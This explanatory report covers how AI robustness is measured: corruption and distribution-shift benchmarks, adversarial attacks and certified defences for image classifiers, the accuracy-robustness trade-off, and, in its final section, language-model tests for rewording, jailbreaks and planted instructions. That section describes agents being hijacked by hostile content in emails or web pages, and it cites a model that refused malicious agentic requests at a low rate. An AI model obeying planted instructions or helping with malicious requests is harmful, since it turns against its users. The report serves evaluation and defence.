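A company that designs its own test will almost inevitably choose conditions it already knows about. Shared benchmarks reduce this problem because every developer faces the same conditions. One of the most influential is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression, to the test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection used for object recognition. Each type has five levels of severity, making 75 corruptions in total.

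Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they scored each model relative to AlexNet, an early neural network. For a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the model's error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, scored 76.7%. Its error rate on clean photographs was 23.9%, about 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it kept only part of its advantage on corrupted images. It did well when the brightness changed (57%) and badly with blur like that of frosted glass (89%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much accuracy each model lost, they found that years of progress had brought almost no gain in robustness.

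Both networks are now long out of date, but the benchmark's design is still used and still criticized. The average gives equal weight to all 15 corruptions, including some, such as snow, that are irrelevant to a hospital's scans. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who think ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it assumes the model has seen no corrupted images before each one it is tested on. A scanner, for example, produces similar grain every day, and a system could adapt to it.

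WILDS consists of ten datasets with real rather than artificial differences between training and test data. The test data come, for example, from hospitals, cameras or regions that were missing or rare in the training data. The results Koh and colleagues report for models trained in the standard way include the following.

| Task | What changed | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
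| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

They also tried three existing training methods designed to cope with such shifts. Except on the toxic comments, these generally did no better than standard training.

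The table does not show how often a new setting causes a large drop, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where performance fell and left out others where it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. WILDS is good evidence that real shifts can seriously reduce performance, but its average drop is probably larger than a developer should expect.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. Koh and colleagues cite research in which models that coped with corrupted images still failed on new datasets. They also cite evidence that a method improved results on a standard image benchmark but worsened them on satellite images. The X-ray company therefore cannot use its grain test as a substitute for testing at the second hospital.

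In 2025 and 2026, researchers adapted these ideas to narrower questions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) sorts image distortions by how much they affect human accuracy. This would be useful for X-rays, since it makes little sense to penalise a classifier for failing on an image too grainy for any radiologist to read. But the field has not settled on common measures. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* still recommends standard metrics only "where available".

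### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy on new data?

A model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each on both. Plotted against each other, on axes that spread out the percentages near 0 and 100, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 would put every point exactly on the line. The $R^2$ was 0.984 for land use in satellite images and 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog.

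The models still lost accuracy on the shifted data, but the loss was predictable, and the model that did best on familiar data usually did best on shifted data too. Changing a model's size or training it for longer changed its accuracy on both kinds of data, but not the relationship between the two. If this held everywhere, buyers could largely ignore robustness tests and pick the most accurate product.

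The exceptions include both of the X-ray company's concerns. One is grain-like random noise, for which the relationship was much weaker. The other is the WILDS tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues reduced it but did not eliminate it by training on images altered in various ways. A 92% score at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at the next, and the company has to collect images from the next one to test its model there.

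Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to plot. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for the same pattern in tabular data, adds a score that gives every category equal weight, because shifts often change how common each category is and accuracy can miss the effect. Pneumonia is rarer at the second hospital, so accuracy could miss the effect there too.

### Testing in operation

Robustness tests continue after launch. Adapting a model to a hospital's computers can involve rounding its numbers more coarsely, which may change borderline answers, so the draft recommends checking that the system still meets its thresholds. Once the classifier is in use, the company has to collect representative data regularly and retest against the same thresholds, more often if the risks are high. A system that keeps learning needs tests on both old and new data, since it may get better at reading this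 year's images while getting worse at last year's. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar checks for Article 15, including monitoring for changes in the data and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic setting to see how the system responds.

Accuracy is hard to measure on new data because the data arrive without correct answers. To measure it every month, someone has to establish which patients really had pneumonia, preferably without relying on the classifier. A possible shortcut is to run several models on the new images and see how often they agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, reports rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 for agreement on two shifted image collections, which means that agreement was good at ranking results from best to worst. But the estimated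 accuracy can still be wrong, and a hospital with one classifier needs to know whether its accuracy is 90% or 80%.

The system can also try to recognise unfamiliar images and pass them to a radiologist. The company would have to test this detection separately, because higher ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee that the system will do it well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that, across 56 image models, detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy only up to about 76%, the level of a standard model. Above that, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy rose.

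### Changes nobody listed

These tests cannot cover changes that nobody anticipated, a weakness they share with any definition that has a stated domain. The X-ray company would probably not think to test for a software update that sharpens every image, or for a new type of implant that casts an unusual shadow.

Success on the listed changes is only weak evidence that a model will handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite research in which training a model on one type of blur did not enable it to handle other types. They discourage developers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C because the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions that are new to them. A company could apply the same idea by having an outside team choose some perturbations and keep them secret until the test. Field trials also help because a busy ward produces combinations of changes that no one would have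 listed.

In its 2021 overview, ISO/IEC acknowledges that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee a system's performance.

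## How is robustness against the worst case tested or proved, and does it cost accuracy?

Testing a system with random noise reveals little about how it handles deliberate attacks, so testers attack it themselves and count how many answers stay correct, or they prove that no change within a stated size can alter a given answer. Training a model to withstand attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, although researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

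### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases a system still gets right under a stated worst-case change. The figure can be interpreted only if the tester describes the attacker. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A white-box attacker can see the numbers inside the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The attacker also has a budget, which limits how much they may change the original image.

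The most common measure of that distance is ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Another measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the budget allows a large change to one pixel or tiny changes to many.

For a classifier $g$, test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and an ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$,

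$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\, i \;:\; g(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \Big\}$$

where # means "the number of". An image counts only if the classifier gets every allowed alteration of it right. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call this property "astuteness" to distinguish it from mere stability. The program that always answers "healthy" is astute only on images of healthy patients.

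The X-ray company sets a budget of 2/255, a change too faint for a radiologist to notice. The classifier gets 80 of the 1,000 test images wrong without any attack, and the attack causes errors on another 510. It still classifies the remaining 410 correctly under the worst allowed change, so its robust accuracy is 41%. Heavy grain, which anyone can see, reduced the number of correct answers by only 130.

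### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can try every allowed alteration, because in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 2/255 leaves up to five possible values for each of about 50,000 pixels. Attack programs therefore search for alterations that cause errors. In projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method, the program calculates how slightly brightening each pixel would change the model's error. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

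An alteration that flips the answer proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. If the program finds no such alteration, one may still exist that the search missed. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. The X-ray classifier's 41% is such a bound, so its true robust accuracy may be lower.

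*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) shows how badly a search for harmful alterations can fail. It tested classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, in one case with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then be zero, but one network still scored 16% under a standard attack. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which harmful alterations exist but the gradients the attack follows don't lead to them. Coarsely rounding a classifier's inputs can cause this, because slightly brightening an image then usually leaves the output unchanged, and the attack can't calculate a useful direction.

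Even a good attack can miss cases that another finds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Across a set of models for small photographs, its new attack broke 455 cases that the standard combination of attacks missed, and missed 263 that the combination broke. Testing with only one of them would therefore have overstated the models' robustness.

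Many published defences looked strong because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes several examples. In 2018, researchers broke seven defences from one leading conference by working around masked gradients. In 2020, a stronger set of attacks lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 models, often by more than 10 percentage points. Another family of defences adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to clean it before classification. These defences failed in 2025, when testers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the random noise often enough.

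Inventors of defences have a reason to stop searching for successful attacks once the result looks good, but honest testers can make the same mistake. In the draft third part of the 24029 series, ISO (2025) devotes only a few lines to measuring adversarial robustness. It calls for the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. For the X-ray classifier, that rate is 59%. Among the attacks it lists as suitable are projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. A supplier could follow the wording by running only the single-step attack and report a misleadingly low rate.

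*SORA* (2026) gives an idea of how large the error can be. A network that had learned to resist a single-step attack on PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images, got 74.9% of clean images right but only 1.9% under a stronger set of attacks with a budget of 8/255. The training method *SORA* proposes reached about 84.9% and 35.5%, respectively.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, is the usual minimum for a credible test of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It is black-box, so masked gradients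 don't affect it. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so a defence's inventors cannot weaken the test by tuning it.

A drawback of fixed settings is that somebody can design a defence that defeats those particular four attacks. The same source cites a checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs against the specific defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, restricts the kinds of model it allows and runs AutoAttack on every entry. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack flags a result as suspicious.

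*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the following leaders for RobustBench's four rankings. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
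| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models use adversarial training, which repeatedly finds changes to the training images that cause errors and adjusts the model until it gets the changed images right too. They also use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that blocks small variations in the model's internal signals, where the effects of an attacker's faint changes to an image would otherwise accumulate.

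The table shows the leaders of a ranking whose newest model dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating earlier ImageNet records for ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 points, using a very large model and training data drawn from the web. The table's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them. Talluri cites an attack that produced lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

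A perfect score on CIFAR-10 is probably not a sensible goal. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the 2,629 attacked images that a leading model got wrong, and classed 727 of them as invalid because the attack had spoiled the image itself. If people could recognise all the images the model got right, their accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. The 75.28% in the table is therefore better compared with 90% than with 100%.

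### Proof by interval bounds

Formal methods, covered in the second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, remove doubt about whether any alterations were missed. The simplest method calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take, from the input to the final score.

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the brightness of two patches of an X-ray on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two intermediate units and a score $s$, and it answers "pneumonia" if the score is positive:

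$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-0.5),\qquad s=2h_1-h_2$$

For an image with $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, the units take the values 0.4 and 0.3 and the score is 0.5, so the answer is "pneumonia". The attacker may change each input by up to 0.05.

1. The input $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and $x_2$ between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. The unit $h_1$ is smallest when $x_1$ is lowest and $x_2$ highest, which gives 0.30, and largest in the opposite case, which gives 0.50.
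3. The unit $h_2$ lies between 0.20, when both inputs are lowest, and 0.40, when both are highest.
4. The score is therefore at least $2\times0.30-0.40=0.20$ and at most $2\times0.50-0.20=0.80$.

The score stays positive, so no attacker with this budget can change the answer, however clever the search.

With a budget of 0.1, the same steps give a score between −0.1 and 1.1. The proof fails because this range includes negative values, but the answer is in fact safe. Within this budget both units are positive, so the score simplifies to $x_1-3x_2+0.5$, and its lowest value is 0.1. The interval method's lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which would require the first patch to be dark and bright at the same time.

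The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an answer that an attacker could change, but incomplete, meaning it fails to certify some answers that are safe. Interval bounds get looser from layer to layer, so they often prove nothing useful about a large network that wasn't trained with them in mind. More exact methods split the problem into cases, which can take far too long on a large model.

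Robust accuracy is at least the share of images that the classifier gets right and a verifier can certify. If a verifier certified 300 of the X-ray company's images, robust accuracy would lie between 30% and 41%. Verifiers can also have bugs, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed some in three established verifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for large networks because it treats the network as a black box. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and takes the most common prediction. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, which is called the smoothed classifier.

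Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, which comes from a normal distribution, and $\underline{p_A}$ a lower bound on the probability that the original classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within the ℓ2 radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 90%,

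$$R=0.5\times\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\approx0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$$

The formula follows from how the noisy copies overlap. When an attacker moves the image slightly, its noisy copies shift with it, but most of them could also have come from the original image. In the worst case, a move of length $r$ reduces the probability of the top answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})-r/\sigma)$. In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces it to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where another answer could be equally likely.

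The user must estimate the lower bound by sampling. If the model labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "pneumonia", the true probability of that label is at least about 90%, with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike the interval proof. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the radius at that confidence level would be only about 1.6. A larger radius needs more copies or more noise, and heavy noise makes the images harder to read.

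### What a proof leaves out

A proof of robustness covers only the stated set of changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to one pixel, but spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of less than 1/255 per pixel. An attacker who may change every pixel by 8/255 can make a total change about eleven times as large as the radius. Rotating an X-ray by a few degrees can also exceed the radius, because many pixels near the edges of bones change a great deal, although a radiologist would still recognise the image.

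Attack tests have the same limitation. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Judged by their worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved. An attacker can choose the method, so the worst result is the relevant one if all those attacks are realistic.

A certificate also applies only to a particular model and image. The X-ray company can certify its 1,000 test images, but new patients will have new images, and the share of test images certified only estimates how often the new ones can be certified. The proof doesn't cover the software that crops the image before it reaches the model, and it doesn't show that the model's answer is right.

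### IBM's tools

Few companies write their own attacks. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, makes testing easier, but a tester still has to choose the right attacks and set realistic limits on the attacker.

IBM researchers also helped to develop the CLEVER score, which estimates, without running an attack, the smallest change that could alter a model's answer. It divides the model's margin by the steepest rate at which an attacker can reduce that margin. In the tiny network, the margin is 0.5 and falls by at most 4 for each unit of ℓ∞ budget (1 from the first input and 3 from the second), so an attacker needs a budget of at least 0.125. Nobody knows the steepest rate for a real network, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring the slope at random points near the image and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima.

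A CLEVER score is not a proof of robustness, because its samples may miss the point where the model's output changes fastest. ISO describes a very similar method and advises testers to use it only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. That advice is also relevant to CLEVER scores quoted in product brochures.

### The case for an unavoidable conflict

NIST writes that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another". *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that the tension can be unavoidable. It constructs an artificial task on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

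Each case in the task has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, any one of them is almost useless, but their average has the same sign as the label in about 99.9% of cases. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

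An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move every weak feature to the other side. The average then gives the wrong label almost every time. But a change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

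An example with 1,000 cases shows why. The strong feature is misleading in about 50 of them. A classifier that is right 990 times makes only 10 mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of those 50. Now the attacker reverses the weak features in the other 950 cases. These now look like the 50, with the strong and weak features in disagreement, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. Because the weak features are now wrong, it gets at most 190 cases right.

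More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, so the large loss of robustness comes from gaining the last few points of clean accuracy. In an X-ray, the strong feature might be a visible cloudy patch and the weak ones faint textures across thousands of pixels. The theorem cannot show whether real images have this structure.

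### The reply from real images

Yang and colleagues took four image collections and measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. After they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, differently labeled images in every collection were more than twice the budget apart.

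If all the images of one category are at least $2r$ away from those of any other, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the nearest category, and a change smaller than $r$ cannot bring an image closer to another category than to its own. The task that Tsipras and colleagues built lacks this gap, because its normal distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

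Their own experiments show that those methods fall short. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.81% of clean images correctly and no attacked ones, while an adversarially trained network scored 83.51% and 43.51%. The adversarially trained network was almost 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new data. On a dataset of house numbers, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images for several robust methods. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy but had a mixed effect on robustness.

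The reply by Yang and colleagues refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these benchmarks, but it is weaker than it looks. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ greatly in some pixel, so a wide gap between images from different categories is only slight evidence that the categories are distinct. The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to learn it from a limited number of images. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that curated benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. Chest X-ray datasets contain many, and even a useful classifier cannot always be robust on them.

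### What recent results show

Recent theory gives more support to the view that robustness need not reduce accuracy much. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best robust classifier with the best ordinary one when a classifier may draw any boundary between two categories. They prove that, for a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the two classifiers' boundaries are at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth, so a small budget moves the boundary only a little.

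This is a distance between boundaries, not a share of correct answers, and the constants depend on the data, so the theorem doesn't give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Its version for limited data may need as many as $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. With ten inputs and a budget of 0.1, that is $10^{30}$ examples. An X-ray has tens of thousands of inputs, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is of little practical use to a company with a few thousand images.

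In practice, adversarial training still tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, published figures exist for exactly the same network with ordinary training. The robust versions had lower clean accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

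Bunzel also reports larger gaps, up to 29.5 points, by comparing robust models with the best ordinary model of any kind, but these gaps combine the accuracy lost to robustness with differences between networks. Another of the averages, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, relies partly on substitutes for missing figures. At least one substitute seems to be a mistake, because the baseline for the top CIFAR-100 model works out to 95.34%, which is the comparison network's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10. The exact matches are more trustworthy, though they too combine figures from different training recipes.

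The accuracy lost to robustness has fallen over time. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024, and one robust model slightly beat its ordinary counterpart. Larger networks and more data probably account for much of the improvement, since progress on a fixed small network has been slow. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), a method from 2020 reached 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one from 2025 reached 82.27% and 50.75%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) suggests that the problem persists partly because a model that reacts less to small differences resists attacks better but may also be worse at telling similar categories apart.

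NIST's cautious wording is therefore justified. Robustness can reduce accuracy, and with present methods it usually does, but nobody has shown that it must on real images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there was very little training data.

Whether the lost accuracy is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. If the X-ray company could retrain its classifier to get 88% on clean images and 65% under attack, instead of 92% and 41%, the new version would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than one image in seven had been tampered with. Few hospitals face tampering at close to that rate, though an insurer that checks suspicious claims might. Even a rare attack could matter more than many ordinary errors if the attacker chooses the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

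### Robustness and fairness

Accuracy does not fall equally for all categories of data. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes one study that found large differences between categories in both accuracy and robustness, particularly in adversarially trained models, and another that found adversarial training can introduce severe disparities between groups of data. A natural remedy is to give the disadvantaged categories more weight during training, but adjusting the weights lowered overall performance in the first study.

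Adversarial training plausibly reduces accuracy more for some categories than others because some are closer to their neighbours. It pushes the boundary between categories away from the training images, and where two categories nearly touch, there is no room to do this for both. Cats and dogs would then lose more accuracy than ships. Early pneumonia resembles a healthy lung more than advanced pneumonia does, so a more robust classifier might become worse at detecting the early cases.

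An overall figure can hide such a loss. If 200 of the company's 1,000 X-rays showed pneumonia, the 410 images counted as robust could be 400 from healthy patients and 10 from patients with pneumonia. Robust accuracy would then be 50% for healthy patients and 5% for sick ones, and the company could still truthfully report 41%. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about clean accuracy and suggest the stricter goal of preserving it in each category.

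Most of this evidence concerns image categories, such as cats or ships, rather than groups of people, so it doesn't establish that robust training harms older patients or ethnic minorities. The survey also mentions research that tried to make text classifiers fairer by using certified robustness to word substitutions. Robustness and fairness both require such a classifier to give the same answer when somebody replaces "he" with "she".

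## How is robustness tested in language models and agents?

"Robustness" has three meanings for a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, and each meaning needs its own tests. The model's answers should stay good when somebody rewords the question, and its behaviour should stay safe when people try to make it misbehave. If it works as an agent, taking actions such as opening web pages or sending emails, it should also stick to the user's task when the material it reads contains hostile instructions.

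### Why definitions made for classifiers fit badly

Suppose the X-ray company adds a language model assistant to its product. The assistant drafts a report on each image and answers radiologists' questions. It also works as an agent that reads referral letters and books follow-up scans.

A language model's report can be correct in many different wordings, whereas the classifier has only two possible answers, one of them right. Two drafts can both be correct even if every sentence differs, but a one-word difference can also make them contradict each other. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different reports. Because a test that only compares two outputs would count this variation as failure, a person or another model has to judge each answer, and the judge's mistakes become part of the result.

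Changes to the input are also harder to measure in text than in images. An attack budget of 2/255 limits how much each pixel's value can change, but text has no comparable scale. Adding the single word "no" before "signs of pneumonia" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Proofs can cover narrow changes, such as swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, but not everything a person might type.

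Agents add a further difficulty because they work in many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the job, it completes only about 82% of jobs. Each action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so a small difference early on can lead to one that nobody tested. Some actions, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger, cannot be undone.

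The general definition of robustness, keeping up a level of performance when conditions change, still works if testers specify the performance and the conditions:

- **Robustness to rewording** means that the quality of the answers holds up when the phrasing changes.
- **Robustness to misuse** means that responses stay safe when the user is trying to get the model to break its rules.
- **Robustness to hostile content** means that an agent keeps doing what the user asked when an outsider has planted instructions in an email, web page or file. Here the user is the victim, not the attacker.

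A model can improve on one of these and not on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, reports that it did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every reported test of hostile content. But when tested as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated.

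### Rewording the question

One of the best-known early attempts to score robustness beside accuracy is HELM, a Stanford University benchmark introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Its makers altered test questions in ways that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typing errors, and counted only the model's worst result on each question. If $s_{ij}$ is the model's score on version $j$ of question $i$, the robustness score over $n$ questions is

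$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\, s_{ij}$$

Suppose a model answers five versions of the same 100 questions and gets 90 right each time. Its robustness score is the percentage of questions it gets right in all five versions. If it misses the same ten questions each time, it scores 90%. If it misses a different ten each time, it scores 50%, because it misses 50 questions at least once. Its average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the average would not show the difference.

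Like robust accuracy, the HELM score counts only the worst case, but the worst of a few prepared versions of an input is much milder than the worst an attacker could find. Adding versions can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same versions.

The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study it cites, the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, was 45 percentage points.

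In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of this apparent sensitivity came from crude scoring methods rather than from the models. One such method looks for an exact string, so it marks "myocardial infarction" wrong if the answer key has "heart attack". Another ignores the model's written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the available options. They conclude that modern models cope with different templates better than researchers had believed.

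*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), from the same month, found that most models scored lower on paraphrased benchmark questions than on the originals. This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, but they varied the template around the question, while this study reworded the question itself. Models may also have seen the original questions in their training data, which would have inflated the original scores and would explain part of the drop. The drop tended to affect more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but this correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

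Tests from late 2026 also give mixed results, depending on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied whether models protect a living being before an object in an emergency. A language model rewrote each of the 285 questions, and two judges checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the facts. The 262 accepted rewrites produced no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living being first. The check is careful, but it covers only tidy rewrites, which are very different from what a frightened person would type on a phone.

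*AlienBench* (2026) found much more variation on an open-ended task in which models imagine alien creatures and are scored on how novel the creatures are. The average score of one model, Mistral Large 4, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request. The model gave only ten responses to each new wording, so chance may account for some of the range. *AlienBench* separately measures whether a new wording changes the models' scores and whether it changes their ranking. If a new wording raises every model's score by two points, a buyer can still tell which model is best, but a published score means little without the exact wording.

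The X-ray company should therefore test its assistant with real questions typed by radiologists, including their abbreviations and mistakes, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. It also needs to look at the worst results. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research in which even strong models did much worse with their least favourable prompts, which were often hard to predict.

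### Trying to make a model misbehave

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, grades the safety of language models with AILuminate, a family of benchmarks. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the benchmarks cover 12 categories of hazard and have more than 59,000 test prompts.

One of these benchmarks measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety rules. Testers first establish a baseline by measuring how safely the model responds when the user is not attacking it. For models that read and write text, MLCommons uses 1,200 prompts that a safe model should refuse, drawn from the 12 categories. Evaluator models grade the responses. The testers then apply widely known jailbreaks and grade the new responses by the same rules. MLCommons calls the drop in the safety score the "Resilience Gap" and reports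 it for each hazard and overall.

MLCommons found that none of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as in ordinary use. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a results page for text models, gives no system the top safety grade, "Excellent", even in ordinary use. Three received "Very Good", which means somewhat better than a reference system. The page does not name the systems, so buyers cannot use it to choose between products. MLCommons still labels the benchmark a draft.

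The Resilience Gap has the same weakness as the performance drop in classifiers, because a model that gives many unsafe responses in both conditions can still have a small gap. A model that refuses every request has no gap. Readers therefore need the safety score for each condition as well as the gap, and a separate test of whether the model helps with legitimate requests.

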